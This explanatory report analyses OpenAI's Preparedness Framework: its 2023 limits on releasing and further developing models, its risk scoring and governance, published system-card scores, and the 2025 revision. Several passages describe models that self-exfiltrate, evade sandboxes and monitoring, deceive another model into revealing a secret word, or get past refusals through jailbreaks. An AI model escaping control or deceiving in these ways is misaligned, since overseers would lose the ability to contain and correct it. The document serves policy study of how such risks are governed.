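# OpenAI's separate limits for deploying and developing AI models, and their use in later safety frameworks

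## What OpenAI's 2023 rule said

On 18 December 2023 OpenAI adopted a rule about which of its AI models it would release and which it would continue developing. "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed," it wrote in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It set the limit for development one level higher, allowing only models with a score of "high" or below to "be developed further". The post-mitigation score is the level of risk that OpenAI assigns to a model with safeguards such as refusals, monitoring and restricted access in place. The pre-mitigation score is the level without them.

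The rule sets separate limits for deployment and development. If a model scores high after safeguards, OpenAI can keep training it but cannot release it. If it scores critical, the top of the scale, OpenAI must also stop making it more capable. This separation fits OpenAI's distinction elsewhere in the document between risks from actively using a model and risks from merely possessing one.

### Safety frameworks

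The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The UK government described the core of the idea in a paper on emerging safety practices as "pre-specifying risk thresholds", committing to particular measures at each threshold, and being ready to pause if those measures are missing. If a company sets its thresholds early, it is harder for it to dispute a bad result once a finished model is ready for release.

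OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had already published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI acknowledged such policies in its text. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was a voluntary promise in 2023. California has since passed Senate Bill 53, which, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their own framework. OpenAI now has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties, alongside the Preparedness Framework.

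OpenAI's 2023 rule covered only what the company called catastrophic risk. A footnote defines this as any risk that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI handled bias, ordinary fraud and factual errors under other policies.

### Four levels and four categories

OpenAI scored each model on a scale with four levels: low, medium, high and critical. Low meant that the risk "is not yet a significant problem", and critical marked the greatest concern. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept only high and critical. Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, explained the reason for measuring risk by saying "We really need to have science" (Axios, *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

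A model received a separate score in each of four tracked categories:

- cybersecurity, meaning use of the model to attack computer systems;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, meaning help with creating such weapons;
- persuasion, meaning the power to change what people believe or do, under which OpenAI also placed deception and social engineering;
- model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and carry out AI research.

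A model that scored high in one of the four categories counted as high overall, even if it scored low in the other three. OpenAI reasoned that capabilities in different fields do not necessarily improve at the same rate. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that none of the four categories covered, and to add categories for any it found.

The table below shows how the levels work for cybersecurity. An exploit is a method of taking advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

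| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for drawing the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Helps attackers, if at all, only with work other than programming, such as translation or sifting stolen data; cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | These tasks do hold attackers back, but the skills are not very specialised |
| Medium | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks (OpenAI's example is a saving of more than twofold), such as turning a known exploit into an attack or remaining undetected | Carrying out an attack is a scarce skill that people mostly learn from experience |
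| High | With software tools, finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against well-defended targets without human help; or carries out such operations from start to finish when a person supplies a detailed strategy | Exploits of this kind are scarce, and attackers of many skill levels could use them |
| Critical | With software tools, finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity, in all software projects, without human help; or devises and carries out new attacks on well-defended targets from a general goal alone | A single actor could cause a catastrophe, for example by attacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own |

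The definitions in the high and critical rows each have two halves joined by "or", so a model needs to meet only one. In the second half of the high definition, a person has to provide a detailed strategy, whereas in the critical one the model works out a strategy from a goal.

The first half of the critical definition is far harder to satisfy, because of the word "all". Read literally, it excludes a model that could break into nine tenths of the world's software. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published the same month as the framework, Mowshowitz (2023) proposed replacing "all" with "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of". He also thought the high and critical levels were so close that a model meeting both halves of the high definition would already be nearly critical. If he was right, a developer would have little time between losing permission to release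 a model and losing permission to improve it. OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them.

### Three safety baselines

OpenAI's 2023 document has three "safety baselines". The first is a security requirement, and the other two are the limits on deployment and development. Summaries of the rule tend to leave out the security requirement, including OpenAI's own. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), which OpenAI published in February before an international summit in Paris to report on its promises, gives only the two limits.

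Under **asset protection**, OpenAI undertook to harden its security against theft of a model once the model scored high in any category before safeguards, or once OpenAI forecast that it would. This pre-mitigation score is a sensible trigger because a thief who copies a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, escapes OpenAI's monitoring and can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything. OpenAI listed steps that hardening "might require", including limiting access to a short list of named people and running the model only in restricted environments, but left the choice of steps to its security team.

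This baseline assumes that the developer keeps its model's weights private. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once the weights are public, protecting them from theft no longer matters, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. OpenAI made no separate provision for such models in 2023, so anyone applying the rule to one would have to judge how well its post-mitigation score still reflected its risk after download.

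If a model scored high before safeguards, OpenAI would not deploy it until safeguards had brought the score down to medium or lower. OpenAI added that "restricting deployment to trusted parties" might itself be an effective safeguard. On that reading, the company could give a very capable model to a few vetted customers and still follow the rule, provided it judged the remaining risk to be medium or lower.

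**Restricting development.** The development limit worked like the deployment limit, but one risk level higher. If a model reached critical before safeguards, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company committed to having enough safeguards to bring the score down to high. These had to be in place by the time the model reached critical during development, not just before release. OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to, a condition the deployment limit did not include.

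The development limit "should not preclude safety-enhancing development", an exception that let OpenAI keep working on a model above the limit to make it safer. OpenAI could continue work that made the model more capable only if it could "reasonably assure" itself that this was safe. It defined neither kind of work. Much research does both, since training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and Mowshowitz warned about this overlap. To check whether OpenAI had kept within the exception, a reviewer would need to know the purpose of each training run, and the 2023 text gives no test for deciding that.

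His sharper complaint was that safeguards should count at the development limit only if they are continuous, so that the model is never at critical, even during training. In his view, nobody knows whether training is safe once a model can hack any computer or escape its developer's control, so a developer should halt before a model becomes critical rather than add safeguards afterwards. The words "or are forecasted to reach" partly address this. In one of the document's worked examples, a forecast that a model will reach critical in cybersecurity within six months halts its training until OpenAI has safeguards that keep the score at high or below. Training may then resume, even if the model would be critical without them. The complaint is strongest for safeguards like refusals, which protect the public from a finished product but do little about a model still in training. Isolation and tight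 access controls suit that stage better, but OpenAI did not specify which safeguards would bring a critical model back to high.

### Deployment, development and internal use

In a footnote to the introduction, OpenAI defined deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact" and development as "the spectrum of activities to enhance the technology".

Neither limit clearly covers use of a model inside OpenAI. If a model scores high after safeguards and OpenAI gives it to its own engineers to write code, the deployment limit does not apply, because the company has released nothing for external impact. On the plainest reading, the engineers are not developing the model further either, since they use it without changing it, and a high score would permit further development anyway. It is less clear how the development limit applies if the model helps to build its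 successor. That work enhances OpenAI's technology in general, but the limit refers to models that "can be developed further", which suggests the model that received the score.

Only the security baseline directly concerns such use. In it, OpenAI suggested giving fewer people access and "deploying only into restricted environments", though this use of "deploying" fits poorly with OpenAI's own footnote on the word. These measures were examples of what hardening might involve, meant to prevent theft, and they set no level of risk above which staff had to stop using a model.

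The gap matters because companies usually use their strongest models internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect companies to want this increasingly, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers, their scarcest employees, helps the leading company extend its lead. They also expect that some of the most capable systems may never be released, in which case a limit on release would never apply to them.

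Legislators have left a similar gap. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces it to product safety law, which treats development and deployment as distinct phases and starts oversight when a product enters the market. OpenAI has since moved away from the two-part scheme. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

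### Who decides

OpenAI divided the work of scoring models and acting on the scores among four bodies. The Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scores up to date and sent a monthly report to the other three. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company, assessed the evidence, and its chair forwarded the case to the leadership with proposed next steps. The leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive named) made the decision. The board of directors received the documents and could reverse the decision.

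Weeks after OpenAI's directors briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) stressed that the board could now hold back a model that the leadership considered safe. In May 2024 OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of the board, which it says can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. OpenAI described the committee's power in terms of releases, so that power supports the deployment limit more clearly than the development limit.

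Only the board could stop the leadership. The leadership appointed the Safety Advisory Group's members after consulting the board, and OpenAI noted "for the avoidance of doubt" that the leadership could make decisions without the group. Mowshowitz considered this the main weakness of the arrangement. He wanted all four bodies to have to approve a risky release or a decision to continue training, and he compared the group's position to that of the engineers before the Challenger space shuttle launch, who could advise against it but not prevent it. The board's power to reverse decisions is a check on the leadership, but it works only if the directors understand a technical dispute well enough, and soon enough, to overrule the chief executive.

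Changes to the framework went through the same process, so the people bound by the limits could also rewrite them, subject to the board. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

It is difficult for anyone outside the company to find out what these bodies decided. OpenAI promised to make its reports and decisions visible to the board and, with redactions, to its staff. It provided for audits by independent third parties, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group or when the leadership or the board asked for one. It did not promise to publish the monthly reports. Outsiders mostly have to rely on system cards, which OpenAI publishes with its major models to describe their tests, known weaknesses and safeguards. OpenAI writes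 these itself, so anyone checking a score against the rule usually starts from the company's own account of how it arrived at that score.

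## Scoring a model and applying the 2023 limits

To apply its 2023 rules on security, release and further development, OpenAI undertook to test each model without safeguards and then again with them.

### Testing before and after safeguards

OpenAI's procedure began with a search for the most dangerous performance it could get out of a model, which it called the "worst known case". It planned to test the base model with prompts tailored to the task, and copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse, such as hacking. None of these versions had safeguards. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples, so a fine-tuned copy gives some idea of what a person with full access to the weights could achieve.

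OpenAI used the results to give the model a pre-mitigation level in each of the four tracked categories. The *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which covers a small model that reasons at length before it answers, describes this step. The Preparedness team runs "indicator" tests, whose results point to a likely risk level. When a result meets or approaches a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group analyses the evidence further before it settles the level. The level is therefore a judgement that an outsider cannot calculate from the test results. The 2023 text is little help because its sample scorecard has placeholders such as "<X%" instead of figures.

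OpenAI then added safeguards and ran the same tests on the safeguarded model to get the post-mitigation level. Its list of possible safeguards included refusals, removing dangerous material from the training data, limiting access to trusted users, and tighter compartmentalisation inside the company. In the sample scorecard, an imaginary model without safeguards can buy extra server space with a lot of supporting software. With safeguards it fails at the same task, and its autonomy level drops from medium to low.

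OpenAI promised to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled or the company made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for gains in efficiency, so a better training method can double it without more chips. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the short interval and noted that Anthropic had committed to testing only at every fourfold increase. OpenAI later said that GPT-4.5 was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, a gain of over three doublings.

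### From scores to decisions

The table covers every combination of overall levels (a model's highest in any category), on the assumption that safeguards never raise a model's risk.

| Level before safeguards | Level after safeguards | Release allowed? | Further development allowed? | Extra security required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Yes | Yes | No |
| Medium | Low or medium | Yes | Yes | No |
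| High | Low or medium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High | High | No | Yes | Yes |
| Critical | Low or medium | Yes, with evidence that the model will not start critical-level tasks uninstructed | Yes, with the same evidence | Yes |
| Critical | High | No | Yes, with the same evidence | Yes |
| Critical | Critical | No | Only work that makes the model safer, unless OpenAI can assure itself that other work is safe | Yes |

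As the text is written, OpenAI could release a model rated critical before safeguards if the safeguards lowered its risk rating two levels, to medium. For example, OpenAI could sell a model able to break into any software in the world if it judged that the model's refusals and other safeguards left only a medium risk.

The deployment limit could also affect models already on the market, because OpenAI wrote that it would "not continue with deployment" of a model that had reached high without adequate safeguards. A model's level can rise after release if users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools, so anyone checking the rule would need to look at later scores as well as the score at launch.

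### Two worked examples

OpenAI ended the framework with two imaginary cases. In one, a newly trained model scores high in persuasion before safeguards, meaning it can change minds about as well as a "country-wide change agent". The Preparedness team puts the new level and supporting evidence in its monthly report, and the chair of the Safety Advisory Group accepts the new level. OpenAI must then withhold the model until safeguards lower the risk to medium. It must also protect the model from the groups most likely to steal it, in this case probably foreign disinformation groups.

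The Preparedness team works out safeguards with other teams, the Safety Advisory Group agrees, and the leadership approves the plan. The board receives all the documents and does not overturn the decision. The team keeps testing the model with and without the safeguards for the rest of development. The model's risk score remains high without them and medium with them. An outside auditor confirms these scores, and OpenAI clears the model for release.

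The other example concerns a model that is not yet dangerous. The Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and now forecasts that cybersecurity risk will reach critical within six months, once a new model finishes training. The team asks for a fast-track decision, and the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the forecast. OpenAI stops training the model until it has safeguards to keep the risk at high or below, and it improves its security against attackers who would now want the model.

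Each month, the team tests the model with its safeguards and a worst-case version without them. Once the team determines that the safeguards keep the risk at high, and an outside audit confirms this, OpenAI may go ahead with training that would bring the model to critical risk if it had no safeguards.

OpenAI made the audit in each example conditional on finding "qualified and effective auditors". It did not name specific safeguards in either example. The safeguards work in both, so neither example covers a case in which testing shows that they have failed, which is where a drafter would most need guidance. OpenAI also did not say how long a pause might last or whether it would tell anyone outside the company about it.

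### The scores OpenAI published

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024, after releasing the text version of the model. Without safeguards, GPT-4o was rated borderline medium in persuasion and low in the other categories. To test persuasion, OpenAI measured how far the model's articles and chatbots shifted people's political opinions, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it beat the human writers in three of twelve comparisons. This result just passed the threshold for medium that OpenAI had set in advance. Given ten attempts at each hacking challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level and 1% of those at professional level.

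OpenAI gave higher scores in early 2025. Improved coding made o3-mini the first model to reach medium in autonomy. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports. It was the first to reach medium in cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI rated GPT-4.5, its largest language model, medium in two categories (*OpenAI GPT-4.5 System Card*, 2025).

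| Model and date of card | Cybersecurity | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Persuasion | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave only pre-mitigation levels in its Preparedness results. For the other three models, it reported medium levels after safeguards too, so none of these cards shows safeguards lowering a level. The online deep research card also includes a table of thresholds in the terms of the April 2025 revision, although OpenAI scored the model on the 2023 scale.

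OpenAI's reasoning model o1 must have scored low in cybersecurity and autonomy, since OpenAI described later models as the first to reach medium in those categories.

No model in the table scored high, so neither limit blocked any of them. System cards accompany released models, so OpenAI could in principle have scored another model high and not released it, but its own statements make this unlikely. If o3-mini was the first model to reach medium in autonomy and deep research was the first to do so in cybersecurity, no earlier model can have scored high in either category. In biology, OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, which would have counted as high. In persuasion, OpenAI called GPT-4.5's test results state of the art and still rated the model medium.

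The 2023 limits came closest to taking effect when OpenAI warned that it expected its models to cross the high threshold for biology "in the near future". Under the 2023 framework, such a forecast was enough to start preparations. OpenAI reported in the deep research card that it was investing more in safeguards and security. Seven weeks later, it replaced the framework. It reported that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the new version, did not reach the revised High threshold in any category.

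### Problems with the two scores

A model that refuses to answer a test question fails it, so the retest can give the same result for a model that cannot help make a weapon and one that can but refuses. In a test about the five stages of creating a biological threat, GPT-4.5 without safeguards scored 59% on the magnification stage, between 19% and 28% on three others, and zero on one. With safeguards it scored zero on all five, which OpenAI attributed to refusals.

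Such a result is reassuring only if the refusals withstand determined attempts to get round them. In OpenAI's other tests, GPT-4.5 resisted 99% of one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals. On a harder set, which testers had built against o3-mini, it avoided unsafe output only 51% of the time. The harder set covered subjects such as extremism and self-harm, so the results do not show how often GPT-4.5 would have helped with a biological weapon, but they do suggest that a score of zero on plain questions is well below the worst case.

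The Safety Advisory Group did not rely on the zeros and kept GPT-4.5 at medium for biology after safeguards. It had already given o3-mini the same levels with safeguards as without, which OpenAI said was "to err on the side of caution". This was prudent, but it meant the post-mitigation score added no information. If a model had scored high before safeguards, the same caution would have kept it at high and blocked its release, however good its safeguards were. To release it, OpenAI would have had to rely on a retest it did not trust or find another way to judge safeguards. OpenAI later called retesting the safeguarded model "flawed".

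The pre-mitigation score also had weaknesses. OpenAI tested a separate research version, with different final training that taught it to help with any request, rather than the model it planned to release with the safeguards switched off. The research version was not always the more capable one. On a set of tasks about acquiring resources and running software unaided, the research version of GPT-4.5 scored 25% and the released version 40%. If the pre-mitigation score is meant to capture the worst case, it should be at least as high as the released version's. It is also unclear whether OpenAI fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.5 for particular misuses, as the 2023 text envisaged. The card names only special prompts and supporting software as methods.

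Refusals can also be too narrow. In the sample scorecard, safeguards lower the persuasion risk from medium to low, but Mowshowitz pointed out that a model trained to refuse political requests could still be dangerously persuasive about everything else. He proposed testing harmless persuasion, because a model that can talk people into keeping a gratitude journal could also sell them branded thank-you cards. OpenAI later trained its reasoning models to refuse political persuasion tasks. GPT-4.5 had similar training, yet it won 72% of rounds in a game that required tricking GPT-4o into saying a secret word. OpenAI noted that the model does not refuse this task. Fooling GPT-4o is weak evidence about fooling people, but the result supports Mowshowitz's point that training a model to refuse in one area does not remove the underlying skill.

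The 2023 text treats restricting a model to trusted parties as a safeguard, but retesting can't measure its effect because the model would score the same whoever used it. OpenAI would have to estimate how far restricting access reduces the risk, and it gave no method for doing so. Mowshowitz was willing to accept restricted access for weapons-related risks and perhaps for cybersecurity. For persuasion and autonomy, he wanted a very small group of users and measures such as keeping the model on machines with no network connection. His distinction makes sense, because vetting users does little when the danger comes from the model itself.

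**Models still in training.** The development limit calls for a post-mitigation score before a model is finished, but it is unclear what that score would mean. In its GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Halfway through that stage, a model has few safeguards to test other than data filtering. OpenAI could count the safeguards it planned to add later, but the score would then be a prediction. It could also count isolation and access controls, but retesting the model would not measure those. In the cybersecurity example, the Preparedness team tests a safeguarded version every month, but OpenAI did not explain how such a version would exist while training was on hold.

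### Reactions in December 2023

Mowshowitz wrote that the framework had exceeded his expectations, and he liked its separate thresholds for release and further training. He thought the framework would work only if OpenAI kept to its spirit. On a scale where medium is 2 and high is 3, he would accept safeguards that brought a model down to a solid 2.0, but not a 2.9 that OpenAI had reached by adjusting the model against its own tests until it passed. He also objected to releasing a model merely because it had not reached high in internal tests, since the public would find abilities that a small team had missed. OpenAI's own cards describe its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, which supports this objection.

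The published scores do not support Mowshowitz's fear about models scoring just under a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium in persuasion on a result that only just crossed the threshold, and it gave o3-mini no credit for its safeguards. However, neither decision restricted release, since the rule permitted it at either low or medium. OpenAI would have had a reason to be generous only with a model that scored high before safeguards. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), his commentary on the revised version, he still stood by "essentially everything" in his 2023 analysis.

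In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* (2023), the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman called the day OpenAI published its framework a good one for AI safety. A day later he "mostly retracted" his praise, because he feared that a system could "very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category". He also wanted a safety buffer like that of Anthropic, which designs its tests to give a warning slightly below the level that worries it. He asked what the limits would achieve if OpenAI had to share its models with its partner Microsoft, which might then release them itself.

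His fear about the "critical" threshold applies mainly to the development limit, since a model that scores "high" already can't be released to the public and must have extra security. But OpenAI could keep training such a model and using it internally, so if the threshold is set too high, the development limit offers little protection against an accident or theft in the meantime. If the threshold were lower, though, OpenAI would have to halt work on models that can do only what skilled people can already do.

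OpenAI could reply that its forecasts serve the same purpose as the missing buffer, and in February 2025 it did warn that its models were close to the "high" level in biology. But a forecast is easier to dispute than a test designed to trigger early.

Careful readers can also apply the definitions differently. *Scaling AI Safely*, an assessment by the Federation of American Scientists, found OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies worth encouraging but "underspecified" and "insufficiently conservative". For example, Mowshowitz guessed that GPT-4 was medium in cybersecurity and low in persuasion. Eight months later, OpenAI rated GPT-4o low in cybersecurity and medium in persuasion. OpenAI said GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code.

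## How the April 2025 revision changed both limits

OpenAI replaced its 2023 rule on 15 April 2025, just before it released o3. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework keeps separate limits for release and development but no longer sets either one as a maximum score. OpenAI now rates what a model can do without safeguards as High, Critical or neither, and then decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A High model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, while a Critical one could create a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

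| Tracked category | What High requires | What Critical requires |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same halt |
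| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same halt |

### The limit on release

Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could release a model that scored high before safeguards only if the safeguards lowered its score to medium. It can now release a High model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it has since done so. The model is still rated High after release, because safeguards do not affect the rating.

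Mowshowitz called this "a rather large retreat on the commitments", but then decided that for High models it was "not a functional change", since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model with enough safeguards around it. The 2023 text did not explain how OpenAI would bring a model down to medium, so readers could hope the company would find its safeguards inadequate and remove the dangerous ability instead. He was disappointed that version 2 left less room for that hope. In it, OpenAI listed the kinds of safeguards it had in mind, and wrote in the change log that reducing risk "generally does not require reducing capability".

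The new wording makes it harder to check whether a release meets the limit. The earlier framework defined Medium risk in each category, so a critic could compare a safeguarded model with that definition. OpenAI did not define "sufficiently minimize", the new standard.

OpenAI's general rule is that every High model needs adequate safeguards before release, but for AI self-improvement its table lists only security controls. Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI would be willing to sell access to any self-improving model short of a superhuman researcher. OpenAI treats High in this category mainly as a milestone by which its safety research and security must have advanced far enough to cope with Critical later. If the main danger is a company using the model to speed up its own research, a limit on release would not help much. A limit on internal use might, but reaching High in self-improvement does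 not trigger one.

### The limit on development

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could keep training a model that scored critical if safeguards brought its score down to high. Version 2 requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise risk during a Critical model's development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. OpenAI had not yet worked out those safeguards, so for all three categories it added an instruction to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

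The halt is stricter than the old limit in one way, because OpenAI dropped the exception for "safety-enhancing development" and the provision that let it continue development if it could reasonably assure itself that the work was safe. Read literally, the halt would stop OpenAI from training a Critical model even to refuse harmful requests more often.

This limit is also easier to end, because it lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard, which OpenAI writes itself. The general requirement still applies after that, so specifying a standard is not enough if the safeguards fall short. OpenAI did not commit to publishing the standard or getting outside approval for it. A reviewer checking this limit would need to see the standard and evidence that the model met it before training resumed.

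Mowshowitz knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate at the Critical level. He repeated his 2023 warning that a pause has to come before a model reaches that level. OpenAI partly agrees, since it requires extra safeguards for models "forecasted to reach" Critical, but its instruction to halt refers to the Critical level itself and does not mention forecasts.

OpenAI also dropped its promise to test a model whenever effective compute more than doubled. It now chooses a checkpoint to test during training if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release. It may still test just as often, but outsiders can no longer call a missed test a breach.

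### What High requires before release

OpenAI already required security for High models in 2023, but it listed only steps that it "might require". Version 2 lists practices that OpenAI "will require" for these models, including strict limits on access, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. These apply during development. Much of the list is ordinary good practice for a company with valuable secrets. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI should already have had most of it in place, because it is too late to protect a model properly once it exists and can be stolen.

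The revision added a rule on internal use. Before OpenAI internally uses a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale, it needs safeguards against misalignment, the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI reasons that a model able to get past its sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach) and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

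This partly closes the gap that the 2023 rule left for models used only inside the company. But OpenAI did not say how many users or copies count as "large-scale", and the rule covers only one category. Mowshowitz asked why it was limited to one, since OpenAI wrote that several categories pose risks from misaligned models. In a separate table, OpenAI listed requiring a report on misalignment safeguards only as a "potential response" for a model that is High in any category and can also act alone for long periods.

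### The changed definitions

Since OpenAI also rewrote the definitions, a model can fall on different sides of the limits in the two versions.

| Category and level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Enables an expert to develop a new threat; or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Gives people with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
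| Biology, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or enables anyone at all to create a known threat; or, when connected to equipment, engineers or synthesises a regulated or new threat without human help | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, when connected to equipment, engineers or synthesises a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
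| Cybersecurity, High | Finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help; or carries out whole operations from a detailed strategy | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Builds working zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" without human help; or devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Builds such exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help; or devises and carries out new attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
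| AI research, High | Carries out open-ended, new machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that are a significant step towards self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| AI research, Critical | Survives and replicates in the outside world, at a profit, with minimal instruction; or copies itself out past current security; or does AI research fully autonomously | Fully automates AI research, either as a superhuman research scientist or by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

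**Cybersecurity.** The revision changed the Critical threshold more than Mowshowitz suggested when he described the new cybersecurity thresholds as reworded but essentially unchanged. To meet the first half of the definition, a model now has to find exploits in many critical systems with strong defences, rather than in all software. Breaking into thousands of badly protected programs therefore no longer counts towards the threshold. OpenAI did not define "many". It used the new wording in August 2026 when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its model Astra.

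The second half of the Critical definition is the same in both versions, so a model that could plan and carry out a new kind of attack given a general goal would also have reached the top level under the 2023 version.

Mowshowitz welcomed the new biology thresholds as stronger and more sensible. The fixed comparison with 2021 supports his view, since OpenAI cannot rate a model below High merely because another recent model already gives novices the same help. But OpenAI also removed two conditions. In 2023, it rated a model high if the model helped experts develop even a weak new threat, because this could be an early sign of catastrophic ones. In 2025, new threats count only if they are highly dangerous, and a model that helps create them is already Critical, so the High level no longer provides that early warning. OpenAI also used to rate a model critical if it enabled anyone to create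 a known threat. Such a model is now only High, and its training can continue.

**AI research.** Mowshowitz questioned the choice of 2024 as the baseline for the High threshold. He thought OpenAI would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025 if it had measured from 2021. His main objection was to the Critical definition. In OpenAI's example, a Critical model would shorten a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, to four weeks and sustain that pace for "several months". If that means three months, OpenAI would have made about three generations of progress by the time it confirmed that the model was Critical. Mowshowitz expected at least four, because each new model would help build the next one faster.

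OpenAI calls this half of the definition a "lagging indicator", so it may serve only as a backstop. The other half, a superhuman research scientist, will probably come first. Mowshowitz thought that was also too late, because the three abilities that counted as critical in 2023 were all well below it.

One of those abilities was self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems. In 2023, this alone was enough to stop further development. Version 2 has no High or Critical level for it. The closest match is "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", one of five new research categories that OpenAI studies without setting levels. OpenAI explained that its threat models for such abilities were not mature enough. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing new test results that suggested models were close to being able to replicate. He noted that self-exfiltration still matters under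 cybersecurity. A model that escaped using a new attack it devised might well be Critical there, but one that used a known flaw might not.

### Why persuasion left the framework

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk meets five criteria, based partly on Meta's framework. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused the harm in the same way with the tools of 2021. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

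OpenAI said persuasion did not meet the criteria but did not say which one it failed. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the revision, OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

Mowshowitz suspected that OpenAI had judged persuasion to fail the last criterion because society can correct the harm later. He replied that persuaded people may not want to correct anything. His argument is stronger for very persuasive models than for the ones OpenAI had tested. At the 2023 critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and he saw no way for society to handle that, even with advance warning. Version 2 does not require OpenAI to check whether a model is approaching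 that level.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research categories. It reasoned that building such a weapon requires scarce materials and equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk without classified information. Mowshowitz found this change acceptable.

### Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports

The 2023 scorecard became a Capabilities Report. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and reaching a preset score on one suggests that the model may have reached High or Critical. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. As before, the decision is a judgement based on all the evidence.

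For the safeguards, OpenAI replaced the retest with a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm in the planned release and matches each with safeguards. It also gives evidence of how well the safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and notes any limitations.

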